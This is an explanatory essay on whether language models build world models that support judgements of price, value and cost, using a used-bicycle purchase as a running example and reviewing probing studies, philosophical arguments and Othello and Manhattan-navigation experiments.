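# Do language models have a world model that supports judgements of value and cost?

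## What the question asks

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. People now use language models not only to answer questions but also to price goods, choose between products, bargain with sellers and run small shops. How well a model can do these things depends partly on what it has learned about the world. Researchers discuss this as a "world model", roughly an internal representation of some part of the world that a system can update and use to predict what will happen.

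A parent might write, "Find a good used bicycle for my daughter, who is seven, at a fair price." A competent friend who took this on would know that children's bicycles are sized by their wheels and that a small seven-year-old may need a smaller wheel than her classmates. They would know roughly what such bicycles sell for in that town, and could tell a rusty chain, which is cheap to replace, from a cracked frame, which makes a bicycle not worth buying. The friend would ask about things only the parent would know, such as whether the girl already rides and whether a younger brother will inherit the bicycle. They would then message sellers, make an offer or two, and stop looking when the money another evening of searching could save was no longer worth the time.

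### From predicting text to following instructions

Engineers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network processes a very large collection of text and code, divided into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the ones before it:

P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1})

An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. If the text is a listing that begins "Girl's bike, 20-inch, hardly ridden, $", a network that has learned the usual range of prices in such listings will put most of its probability on numbers like 50 or 70 and very little on 900. Training therefore rewards some knowledge of prices, but a listing gives the seller's asking price and rarely includes what a buyer paid or whether the brakes worked.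 The standard penalty also depends only on the probability given to the correct token. If the right number is 60, putting probability on 65 adds exactly as much to the penalty as putting the same probability on 600, although to a buyer those are very different mistakes.

This stage produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as good at continuing text plausibly and bad at following instructions. Given the parent's request, it might well continue with another parent's request, since forum posts often follow one another. Post-training changes what the network is for. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, distinguishes the main methods by what the model learns from each: form from demonstrations, taste from human preferences, and judgement from rewards that a program can check. In the preference method, as *The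 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. With checkable rewards, the score depends on the outcome itself, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. Current pipelines combine all these methods with feedback from interaction, according to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026).

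Reward training works by sampling answers, scoring them, and shifting the model towards the answers that scored higher. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity to be maximised as

average of [ r(x, y) / c − D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the score and c a scaling constant. The last term measures how far the model π has drifted from the model π_ref that it started as, and it keeps the training from wrecking the model's fluency. One consequence is that the starting point matters a great deal. Clay and colleagues tried to teach models a line from a film, with a reward only when the complete line appeared. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned it, after some 40 steps without progress. A smaller one that began at about 0.5% never did. Partial credit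 for near misses removed much of this obstacle, and let models learn outputs that had almost no chance at the start.

The bicycle purchase is much harder to score than a sum. The real test is whether the girl is still riding the bicycle in October, and that result comes late and carries little information.

What a language model computes when it predicts a token is an empirical question. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model cannot judge anything because it "just predicts tokens". That argument leaves out post-training and treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does.

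### Three things people call a world model

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The definitions Mitchell collects in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* are narrower, and most require the representation to capture causes. People argue heatedly in public about whether text prediction can produce a world model, and the answer depends a good deal on which of three things they mean.

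The least demanding kind of world model is a store of facts, such as wheel sizes, brand reputations, the price of a new bicycle and the usual discount for a used one. A language model can store such facts in its weights during training, and could use them to give the parent a sensible general answer about what to look for and what to expect to pay. But the facts become outdated, and they don't include anything about the blue bicycle that someone across town listed this morning.

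A representation of the current state that is kept up to date is different. Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, illustrates this with a story about presents. Each sentence updates a record of who has what. After "she gave it to him", the record shows that he has the present and she does not, although no sentence states that she no longer has it. The record leaves open anything the story has not settled. In the bicycle errand, the state would include which sellers have replied, which bicycle is no longer available, how much of the budget remains, and the parent's passing remark that the girl is tall for her age.

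Engineers have a mathematical version of this, the belief state, which gives a probability for each way things might be, given everything observed so far. Zhu describes how a system updates it in two steps. The system first predicts how the situation has changed since the last observation, then corrects that prediction using the new observation. In an invented example of the correction, one in five bicycles of this sort has a hidden fault, and 60% of sellers with faulty bicycles would decline to send a photograph of the brakes, compared with 15% of sellers with sound ones. If the buyer asks for the photograph and the seller declines, the probability of a fault rises from 20% to 50%, because a faulty bicycle with a seller who declines (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12) is as likely as a sound one with a seller who declines (0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12).

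The third thing is a model that predicts the results of actions. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Zhu writes such a model as the probability of the next observation given the history and a chosen action. Some developers now train language models to make these predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of digital environment, including web pages and Android phones, and its model generates the text of what an agent (a language model that acts through tools) would observe after a given click or command. For the bicycle, such a model would bear on whether an offer of $50 will get a counter-offer or no reply, and whether waiting a week will turn up a better bicycle or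 lose this one.

A system can have some of these without the others. With facts alone, it could quote a good price for a bicycle that sold yesterday. An accurate running record would prevent that mistake, but the system could still lose a willing seller by failing to predict that its first offer would insult them. The definition at the start of this section includes both updating and prediction, so it requires the second and third together.

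Andreas suggests treating world models as a matter of degree, and compares models of the solar system. A map shows which planet lies furthest out. An orrery, a clockwork model turned by a crank, also shows when planets will line up. Of the three, only a physical simulation can show what would happen if two planets changed places. A list of typical bicycle prices is like the map, because it cannot show what a particular seller would accept if the buyer offered cash today.

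### Price, value, cost and stakes

In everyday speech, people use "price", "value" and "cost" interchangeably, and a system that does the same will give bad advice. Price is the amount of money a thing sells for on the market. Value is what a thing is worth to a given person, here the most that this family would give up to have the bicycle. Cost is everything they give up to get it, including time.

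Say the blue bicycle has a price of $90, which is fair for its type, and is worth $150 to the family. It needs $20 of parts, and collecting it takes two hours of the parent's time, valued at $25 an hour. The total cost is $160, which is more than the bicycle is worth to the family, so they should leave it. A neighbour's bicycle at $120 that needs nothing is the better purchase, although its price is higher and perhaps a little unfair. Nobody could work this out from prices alone, because value depends on facts about the family, most of which have never appeared in any text.

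Stakes are how much someone gains or loses depending on whether a decision is right. For someone buying a bicycle, a 5% chance that the front brake fails on a hill deserves more attention than a 50% chance of overpaying by $15, because the brake failure could do much more harm. How sure the buyer should be before acting depends on how much they would lose by buying a bad bicycle and by passing over a good one.

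The question also involves grounding, the connection between a representation and the things it is about. Millière and Buckner trace the problem to Stevan Harnad, who observed in 1990 that nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, since each definition leads only to more words. A model trained on text seems to be in a similar position, although people who had handled real bicycles wrote much of that text, which gives the model an indirect link to them. Philosophers disagree about how much such a link matters. In the errand, a representation of "worn brakes" helps the parent only if it varies with the state of the brakes on this particular bicycle. For that, the system needs a photograph, an honest description from the seller, or someone to squeeze the levers.

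### Reading a network's hidden states

A correct price can come from a memorised listing or from a representation that would also serve for an unfamiliar bicycle, and the answer itself will look the same. Researchers therefore look inside the network as well. While it processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple model that researchers fit to these lists to test whether they can read some quantity from them:

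estimate = weights × hidden state + constant

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. If one had only three, say 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had weights of 30, 10 and 20 and a constant of 40, the estimated price would be 60 − 10 + 10 + 40, or $100. To fit the probe, a researcher leaves the language model unchanged and records its hidden states for many goods with known prices. The researcher then picks the weights and constant that give the smallest errors, and tests the probe on goods not used in the fitting.

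The probe has to be simple because, as Andreas stresses, a large, flexible one might learn to do the task itself, and its success would then reveal little about the language model. Even a simple probe's accuracy needs a baseline. Andreas and colleagues probed for the contents of beakers after a series of pouring and mixing instructions and recovered the state of about 75% of them, but assuming that no beaker ever changed already gives 63%. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also recommend fitting the same probe to random labels and seeing how much better it does on the real ones.

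A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues give two main reasons. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the quantity, as a brand name is with a price, or the network may encode the quantity but never use it in later layers. Millière and Buckner make the same distinction in their account of representation, which requires both that an internal state carry information about a thing and that this information guide what the system does.

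To test for use, researchers have to intervene. They can subtract from the hidden state h the part that lies along the probe's direction w,

h_new = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and see whether the model's answers get worse. They can also take that part from a text about an expensive bicycle, insert it while the model processes a text about a cheap one, and see whether the quoted price goes up. Neither test is airtight. The network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, so that removing one changes nothing, and a removal can damage neighbouring information too.

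Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the information a probe can find in a model differs from the information the model uses. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and split the hidden state into 16,384 component features. They then ranked the features twice, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing that many at random flipped 1%. When the rankings came from one half of the data and the test from the other, the gap shrank,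 with 12% flipped by features high on both lists and 8.5% by those high only for the probe. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, and this is one probe in one model. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a model sets its offer by a price just because a probe can recover that price.

### The steps of a practical judgement

The parent's request breaks down into roughly five pieces of work.

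1. Estimate prices: what bicycles like this one sell for, here and now, and how uncertain that figure is.
2. Judge quality and fit. The frame and brakes have to be sound, and the bicycle has to suit this child.
3. Estimate one's own costs. For a person these are mostly hours. A language model's work also takes time, uses tokens that someone pays for, and may call on paid services, and a search that costs $30 to save $10 has gone wrong.
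4. Weigh the errors. A doubtful brake and a doubtful paint job call for different amounts of checking.
5. Act consistently over time, which means keeping to the budget, remembering what one has promised to which seller, and noticing when the situation has changed.

They draw on different abilities. Stored facts help a lot with the first but not much with the second, where the evidence is in the object itself. The third requires a system to predict its own behaviour, and its training text may contain very little about that. The fifth requires an up-to-date record of the situation and some idea of what each action will lead to. There is no reason to expect a system that does one well to do the others well, so a test of one is weak evidence about the rest.

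Errors also accumulate. A system that got each of five steps right 90% of the time would get all five right only 59% of the time if the failures were independent. They are probably not independent, since a wrong price at the start can spoil the offer, the bargaining and the decision to stop looking.

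## Arguments for and against world models in text predictors

Several well-known arguments are meant to settle from general principles whether a text predictor can have a world model. Some start from the material a language model learns from, and others from what a world model or a judgement has to be. These arguments often address different questions. For instance, an argument about whether the word "bicycle" means anything when a model uses it can be correct without showing whether the model will price a bicycle correctly.

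### Form and meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave one of the most discussed arguments against in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In outline:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (the words themselves) and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to get across.
2. A system trained only on text receives form and nothing else.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples that show only one side of it.
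4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Their illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistics of the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. This works for small talk, but when the other islander faces a bear with only some sticks and asks for help, the octopus can't give a useful reply.

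Millière and Buckner explain that the replies depend on which theory of meaning one holds. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word refers to a thing through a chain of use that leads back to it, regardless of what the speaker knows. If language models belong to the community that passes words along, their word "bicycle" refers to bicycles. Critics object that on Kripke's account a speaker must also intend to use the word as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Another school holds that a concept's meaning lies in its connections to other concepts, and text shows many of these connections. That would explain how "perpetual motion machine" can have a meaning although no such machine exists.

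Kripke's reply is of limited help to a buyer, because his point was that people can refer to something while being ignorant or mistaken about it. Anyone can talk about a folding bicycle without knowing what one costs, so a model could mean what it writes and still price badly. The original argument is also weaker for prices than for most things, because a listing puts the description and the asking price side by side, and a model can learn how they relate from text alone. But the listing doesn't show how the description relates to the actual bicycle.

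Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière attack a different part of the argument. A representation must be able to be wrong, so there must be something it is supposed to track. In pretraining, internal states survive because they help predict tokens. But in post-training on human preferences, they argue, states survive because they contribute to answers that meet standards such as factual accuracy, and this gives them the function of tracking the world. On this view, cameras and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. If they are right, a lot depends on what the raters check, because raters who reward a plausible price without looking up any sales will select for plausibility rather than accuracy.

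### Persistent records

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines world models in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (June 2025) as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of a set of things in some part of the world. His examples include a database of people and their addresses, a physics engine’s list of objects and their positions, and the record an ant updates of its own location as it wanders, which lets it walk straight home.

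Marcus argues that to act reliably while a situation changes, a system needs a record of the world that it can update. Nobody can point to the place in a language model where all the information about a given person is stored, or to the procedure that updates it. He concludes that language models lack world models and that this explains their odd failures. For example, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. It also called the American actor Harry Shearer British, although the first page of his Wikipedia article gives his birthplace. Marcus attributes the losses of a small shop run by Anthropic's model Claude to the same lack of a world model.

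Nobody can point to such an entry in a language model, but that is a weak reason to conclude that none exists, since nobody can point to one in a brain either. Marcus himself accepts one seemingly solid counterexample, a network trained on the board game Othello. He also cites Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, who argue that language models encode simple facts faithfully but do not decode them faithfully. If that is what happened with Shearer, the model had the right fact and failed to use it. The buyer still gets a wrong answer, but the remedy would differ from the one for a missing fact.

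The blogger Scott Alexander answered an earlier version of the argument before the release of GPT-4. He asked a five-year-old Marcus's test questions, and she got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. If silly mistakes prove that a system has no world model, then the child has none. But a five-year-old has all the parts of the brain that adults have, and on Alexander's account she runs the same processes less well. Many adults also make such mistakes, judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Alexander concludes that "humans only have world-models the same way we have utility functions". A utility function is the consistent numerical ranking of outcomes that economists ascribe to an ideal chooser, and real people's messy thinking approximates it only when things go well.

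One child is a tiny sample and GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the argument still shows that a strange mistake is poor evidence that a model of the world is entirely absent. It doesn't show how common such mistakes are or whether anyone will catch them. Alexander also noted that newer versions had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's earlier lists, so any particular example from 2025 may already be out of date.

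Quanta Magazine uses the phrase "bags of heuristics" for disconnected rules of thumb that don't add up to a consistent whole. A language model that works this way may still price an ordinary used children's bicycle well enough by taking half the price of a new one, adding a bit for a respected brand and subtracting for rust. A rusty forty-year-old racing frame is harder, because one rule lowers the estimate for age and another raises it for appeal to collectors. The answer could then depend on which rules the wording of the listing triggers. A human dealer also uses rules of thumb, but may notice that they conflict and look up some sales.

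Marcus calls web search a partial workaround for missing knowledge. A spreadsheet of sellers, offers and money left can similarly stand in for an internal record of an errand. It is persistent, stable and easy to update, and an agent that reads and revises it at the right moments has most of what Marcus asks for. The record sits outside the network, but that hardly matters for keeping to a budget.

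### Predicting people and predicting events

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in developing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. He made his case against language models in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He first argued that a world model lets a system predict what will happen, while a language model learns from records of what people said and did, so it can predict what a person would say. He concluded that a language model imitates beings that have world models without having one itself.

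The second argument is that language models lack a goal. Prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so there must be a standard for what is true. For a system that acts, reward provides that standard, because the right action is the one that brings more reward. Predicting tokens is not a goal in Sutton's sense, because the system's predictions don't affect which tokens arrive. Without a goal, there is no right thing to say, so there is no standard by which the model's supposed knowledge could be correct.

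Patel objected that a model trained by reward to solve olympiad mathematics does seem to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute what follows from a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of actions in the world from experience. Patel also pointed out that a model will give a prediction if asked what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but denied that the answer was a prediction in any substantial sense, because the model would not be surprised by a different outcome or change because of it.

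In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel concedes that developers do not specifically train language models to predict how their own actions will change the world. For him, the important question is whether a model of people helps a system start learning from real outcomes. He thinks it obviously does, since nobody could have trained a model from scratch by reward to win olympiad gold. The film line that Clay and colleagues could not teach their smaller model by reward is a small example of the same difficulty. Patel also notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which started from human games, was already superhuman, although AlphaZero, which started without them, was better. He thinks that whether to call the starting point a "world model" is a question of words.

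That is a good answer about the future of the technology, but it is less useful to someone who wants help buying a bicycle this week from a model that has learned little from the outcomes of purchases. Sutton's distinction between predicting what people say and predicting what happens is useful for that buyer. A seller's reply to a $50 offer is both something a person says and something that happens, so a model that predicts the reply also predicts an event. The same holds for the asking price on a listing. Whether the brakes will hold on a hill and how many evenings the search will take are events, but they are not things people say. Sutton's first argument is therefore stronger against a model's judgements of a bicycle's quality and how long the search will take than against its predictions about asking prices or bargaining.

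The second argument is much weaker once someone supplies a goal. It is a fact that buying the blue bicycle would have left the family $10 worse off. But the parent has to say how much the bicycle is worth to them, because a model that learned only from other people's words has no standard of its own for judging that.

Sutton was more conciliatory in 2026 on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he appeared with Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab. He called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and put the fluent use of language at 20 to 25% of intelligence. His main complaint was that they stop learning, because a model's weights never change once people are using it. He and Javed connect this with what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent has to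 make do with approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Sutton had mentioned to Patel the difference between what the particular people one works with like and what average people like. Value to a particular person differs from market price in much the same way.

Javed granted in the same conversation that a user can change a model's state by giving it more context, and that the coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model from users' data. If the parent writes that the girl is tall for her age, the model can use this for the rest of the errand. But it would need stored notes or further training to learn from what went wrong this year and buy better next year.

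Sutton also said that nobody in the field has yet shown a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it, though he acknowledged there might be a counterexample. Some researchers are trying to build such a system separately from language models. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, which generates three-dimensional scenes, and Yann LeCun's start-up AMI Labs, which aims to build systems that understand the physical world and plan complex sequences of actions. A better grasp of physics would help a system assess a cracked frame, but it might not help much in predicting what a seller will accept.

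### What accurate prediction requires

The main argument in favour is associated with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024. Text results from things that happen in the world, such as illnesses, sales and quarrels. A predictor can at first improve by learning surface regularities, but eventually it can become more accurate only by modelling whatever produced the text. Since training optimises for accuracy, a good enough text predictor will therefore contain a model of the world.

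The newsletter post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example. A model must predict the next words of a case history that begins with a bat farmer who has a cough. A weak model predicts "fever" because coughs and fevers often appear together. To keep improving over many such histories, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, although the doctors who wrote them only had to record what they saw. This also answers part of Sutton's first argument, because much text records what happened, so predicting it involves more than predicting what people would say.

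The weak point of the argument is the phrase "good enough". The argument describes where ever more accurate prediction would lead, but a real model stops short of that, perhaps with a large collection of heuristics. The training penalty also gives little weight to some things that matter a great deal to a buyer. For each token, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose one bicycle listing in a hundred contains hints of a cracked frame, and understanding them raises the probability of a single later word from 0.3 to 0.9. This lowers the penalty on that word by ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If each listing has 100 words and each word is one token, the average reduction is about 0.0001 per token. Training uses enormous amounts of text, so even a small reduction may be worth learning. Still, the incentive to learn a fact depends on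 how often it helps to predict a word, and a cracked frame can injure a child even if people rarely write about it.

The process that produced a text also affects what a model must learn to predict it. A seller sets an asking price after looking at other listings, hoping for a bit more and expecting to come down. Predicting asking prices perfectly would require a good model of sellers, but not necessarily of what buyers end up paying.

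Sutskever himself no longer expects scale alone to be enough. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, is giving way to another age of research. This doesn't affect the argument about perfect prediction, but it makes it less safe to assume that larger models will achieve such prediction through scale alone.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), Alexander raises a further objection to the redescription fallacy. He thinks the claim that a model "just predicts tokens" confuses levels. The genome could not encode everything a person needs, so evolution produced brains that learn by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting their connections when the prediction fails. At that level people are predictors too, and at the levels where people are more than predictors, so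 is an AI. The comparison answers an easy objection to language models, but people and models still predict different things. A person who squeezes a brake lever is corrected by how the brake responds, while a model in pretraining is corrected by what someone wrote about a brake.

### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their argument is based on what an agent can do instead of how it learned. They are arguing against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

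The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A world model, in this setting, is any approximation of those probabilities with a bounded error. The theorem assumes that

- the agent sees the full state and does not choose at random;
- the probabilities stay the same over time;
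- every state can be reached from every other, and there are at least two actions.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals ("reach this state, then that one") or an either-or combination of such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, its chance of success is at least 90% of the best agent's.

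The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know what an agent's behaviour implies about the chance that a seller will accept $50 for a bicycle listed at $70. The researcher asks the agent to make 20 such offers and get either at most r acceptances or more than r, whichever it chooses. Each alternative requires a different opening move, say a text message for the first and a phone call for the second, so the agent's opening shows which one it is pursuing. At r = 0, a good agent chooses "more than r", which is almost certain to succeed. The researcher then raises r until the agent switches. If the true chance is 30%, an ideal agent switches at r = 6, the median number of acceptances in 20 tries. The median is 6 only when the chance is between roughly 28% and 33%, so the researcher can infer the probability to within that range from the switch,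 even though the agent never stated it.

A less than ideal agent may switch a little early or late, since choosing wrongly between two nearly equal alternatives costs it little. Richens and colleagues show that the error of the extracted estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this guarantees an estimate within about 0.16 for goals of depth 20 and within 0.05 for depth 200, so longer plans require a more accurate model. The guarantee is about the real environment, which makes it stronger than older results in decision theory that only ascribe beliefs to an agent to fit its behaviour, which is possible even if the agent acts at random.

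The theorem may not apply to text predictors. A base model does not pursue goals that someone sets for it. Its output probabilities model how text continues, but whether they also contain a model of bicycles is the original question. Richens and colleagues also prove a second theorem, about agents that only pursue goals they must reach with a single action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes, because it only needs to have learned which action is best, not how good each action is. Picking the better of two listings is a task of this kind.

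A language model that works as an agent comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, since people do give it goals with many steps. But if it is bad at long tasks, the theorem guarantees very little. An agent with 1% of the best possible success rate at depth 20 gets an error bound above 1, which any guess would satisfy. The paper's experiments are more encouraging. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. They did this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which is much smaller than a real market such as the one for used bicycles.

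*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of the other assumptions. It extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, such as a purchase where the seller knows about a fault and the buyer does not. It also covers agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do, provided δ is below one half. The agent needs to be competent at fewer goals, since either-or goals with two alternatives are enough. The paper still assumes that the probabilities stay fixed over time, but in a real market they change with the season and the economy.

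The formula also matters when rare outcomes have high stakes. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 200 has an error bound of about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. An agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence while acting as though a 1% chance of brake failure were 0% or 2%. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions. Those may be the transitions that matter most for avoiding serious mistakes.

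Marcus adds a different reservation in a footnote to his essay: a function that predicts the next state is not what he means by a world model, which has to represent particular things and their properties. His intuition is that such functions will not suffice for general intelligence. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it or has learned all of the causes. For example, an agent could bargain well in one town even if its choices don't reveal whether slow sales lower asking prices or high asking prices slow sales. The direction of cause would matter in a new town with different habits.

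For prices and costs, the theorem is perhaps most useful in reverse. If an agent's choices imply badly wrong probabilities for sellers' replies, faults or delays, it cannot be close to the best possible on long errands that depend on those events, however fluent its messages to sellers are.

### Whether judgement requires caring

Some philosophers think an accurate model of the world is not enough, even if an agent uses it well. John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith developed this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he distinguishes judgement from reckoning, the calculation computers excel at. On his view, judging means holding an opinion answerable to how things really are and giving it up when it turns out to be wrong. That takes a commitment to getting it right and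 some concern for what depends on it. Smith argues that present systems lack this concern and therefore only reckon.

This is somewhat plausible in the bicycle errand. Concern for the girl will lead a friend to notice facts that were not on the list, such as a hairline crack, and to turn down a bargain because something feels wrong.

The best reply distinguishes the function of caring from the experience of it. Patrick Butlin, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select actions because they help to achieve a goal over several steps. Many agents built on language models arguably meet this test. Butlin holds that to have desires, a system must also reason with its goals and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language-model agents do not meet this second test, because they get their goals from their designers. They can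 therefore respond to success and failure without wanting anything. Similarly, a surveyor who is indifferent to the buyer can value a house accurately, because a fee, a reputation and liability for mistakes give the surveyor reason to be accurate.

Smith could answer that the surveyor cares about something, if only a reputation, and that a language model has nothing comparable to lose. So the disagreement is about whether rewards, checks and a responsible person can replace a friend's concern. For a market price they probably can, since the next sale shows whether the estimate was good. The bicycle's value to the family is harder to judge this way, because a caring friend also helps by knowing which questions to ask. The system itself loses nothing from a wasted Saturday or a bad frame, so someone has to include those losses in its instructions or training before they can affect what it does.

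## Tests with game boards, street maps and simulated environments

The Othello network, the one counterexample Marcus accepts, belongs to a series of experiments that test for world models directly. Researchers pick a small world whose true state they know at every step, train a network on sequences from it, and compare what the network has learned with that state. They couldn't do this for the used bicycle market, because nobody has a complete record of it.

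### A game board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. One move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and its only task was to predict the next move. It received no rules and no picture of the board. In one version of the training data, a program had picked every move at random from the legal ones, so the only thing to learn was which moves were legal. There are far too many possible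 games for a network to memorise.

The researchers then trained probes that could read the contents of each square from the hidden states. Linear probes did badly when they had to classify discs as black or white. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes work well when they instead classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that represents the board this way can use the same computation on every turn. A probe can therefore fail just because the researchers guessed the wrong encoding, even if the network does represent the board.

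The more important evidence came from editing the network's hidden state. The researchers changed the part that encodes a square so that it represented the other player's disc, and left the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the edited board. The edit should not have had this effect if the network had been matching patterns in the list of moves. Othello-GPT therefore uses its internal board to predict moves, which a probe alone could not have shown.

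In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. All seven learned the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, and the features they learned were very similar.

Othello-GPT is a language model only in the sense that it predicts tokens, but Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that large models trained on ordinary text also encode space and time in a linear form. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a map of the world appears when the codes for place names are projected onto a suitable plane. This map is more than a list of separate facts because it puts places in the right relation to each other. But it corresponds to the map in Andreas's comparison, not to the orrery. Locations such as Lisbon's don't change while the model reads, so a model could encode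 them without tracking a changing situation.

### Good directions from a bad map

A network that nearly always predicts a legal move may have learned very little about the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board. Two very different positions can allow the same next moves and differ only in which longer sequences of moves are legal.

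Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The compression test compares two partial routes that have reached the same place and have the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. In the bicycle errand, a buyer with $60 left should have the same options whether they spent the rest on a lock or a helmet. The distinction test compares two different situations and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal in only one of them.

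The researchers applied the tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of turns such as "N NW E". One network learned from shortest paths and another from "noisy" shortest paths, which imitate traffic by randomly changing street lengths. A third learned from 91 million random walks.

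By the usual measures all three did very well. Their next turn was legal almost every time, and a linear probe could recover the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The new tests gave a different picture (1.00 is a perfect score):

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% random detours |
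|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% |

The researchers created detours without closing any streets. At each step, with a small probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one and let it continue from there. A driver with a map would find a new route. With detours at one turn in a hundred, the shortest-path network failed on almost a third of its trips, and at one in ten it failed on nearly all of them. The random-walk network handled detours much better, but when the researchers forced the legal turn it rated least likely three times out of four, it completed only about half its trips validly.

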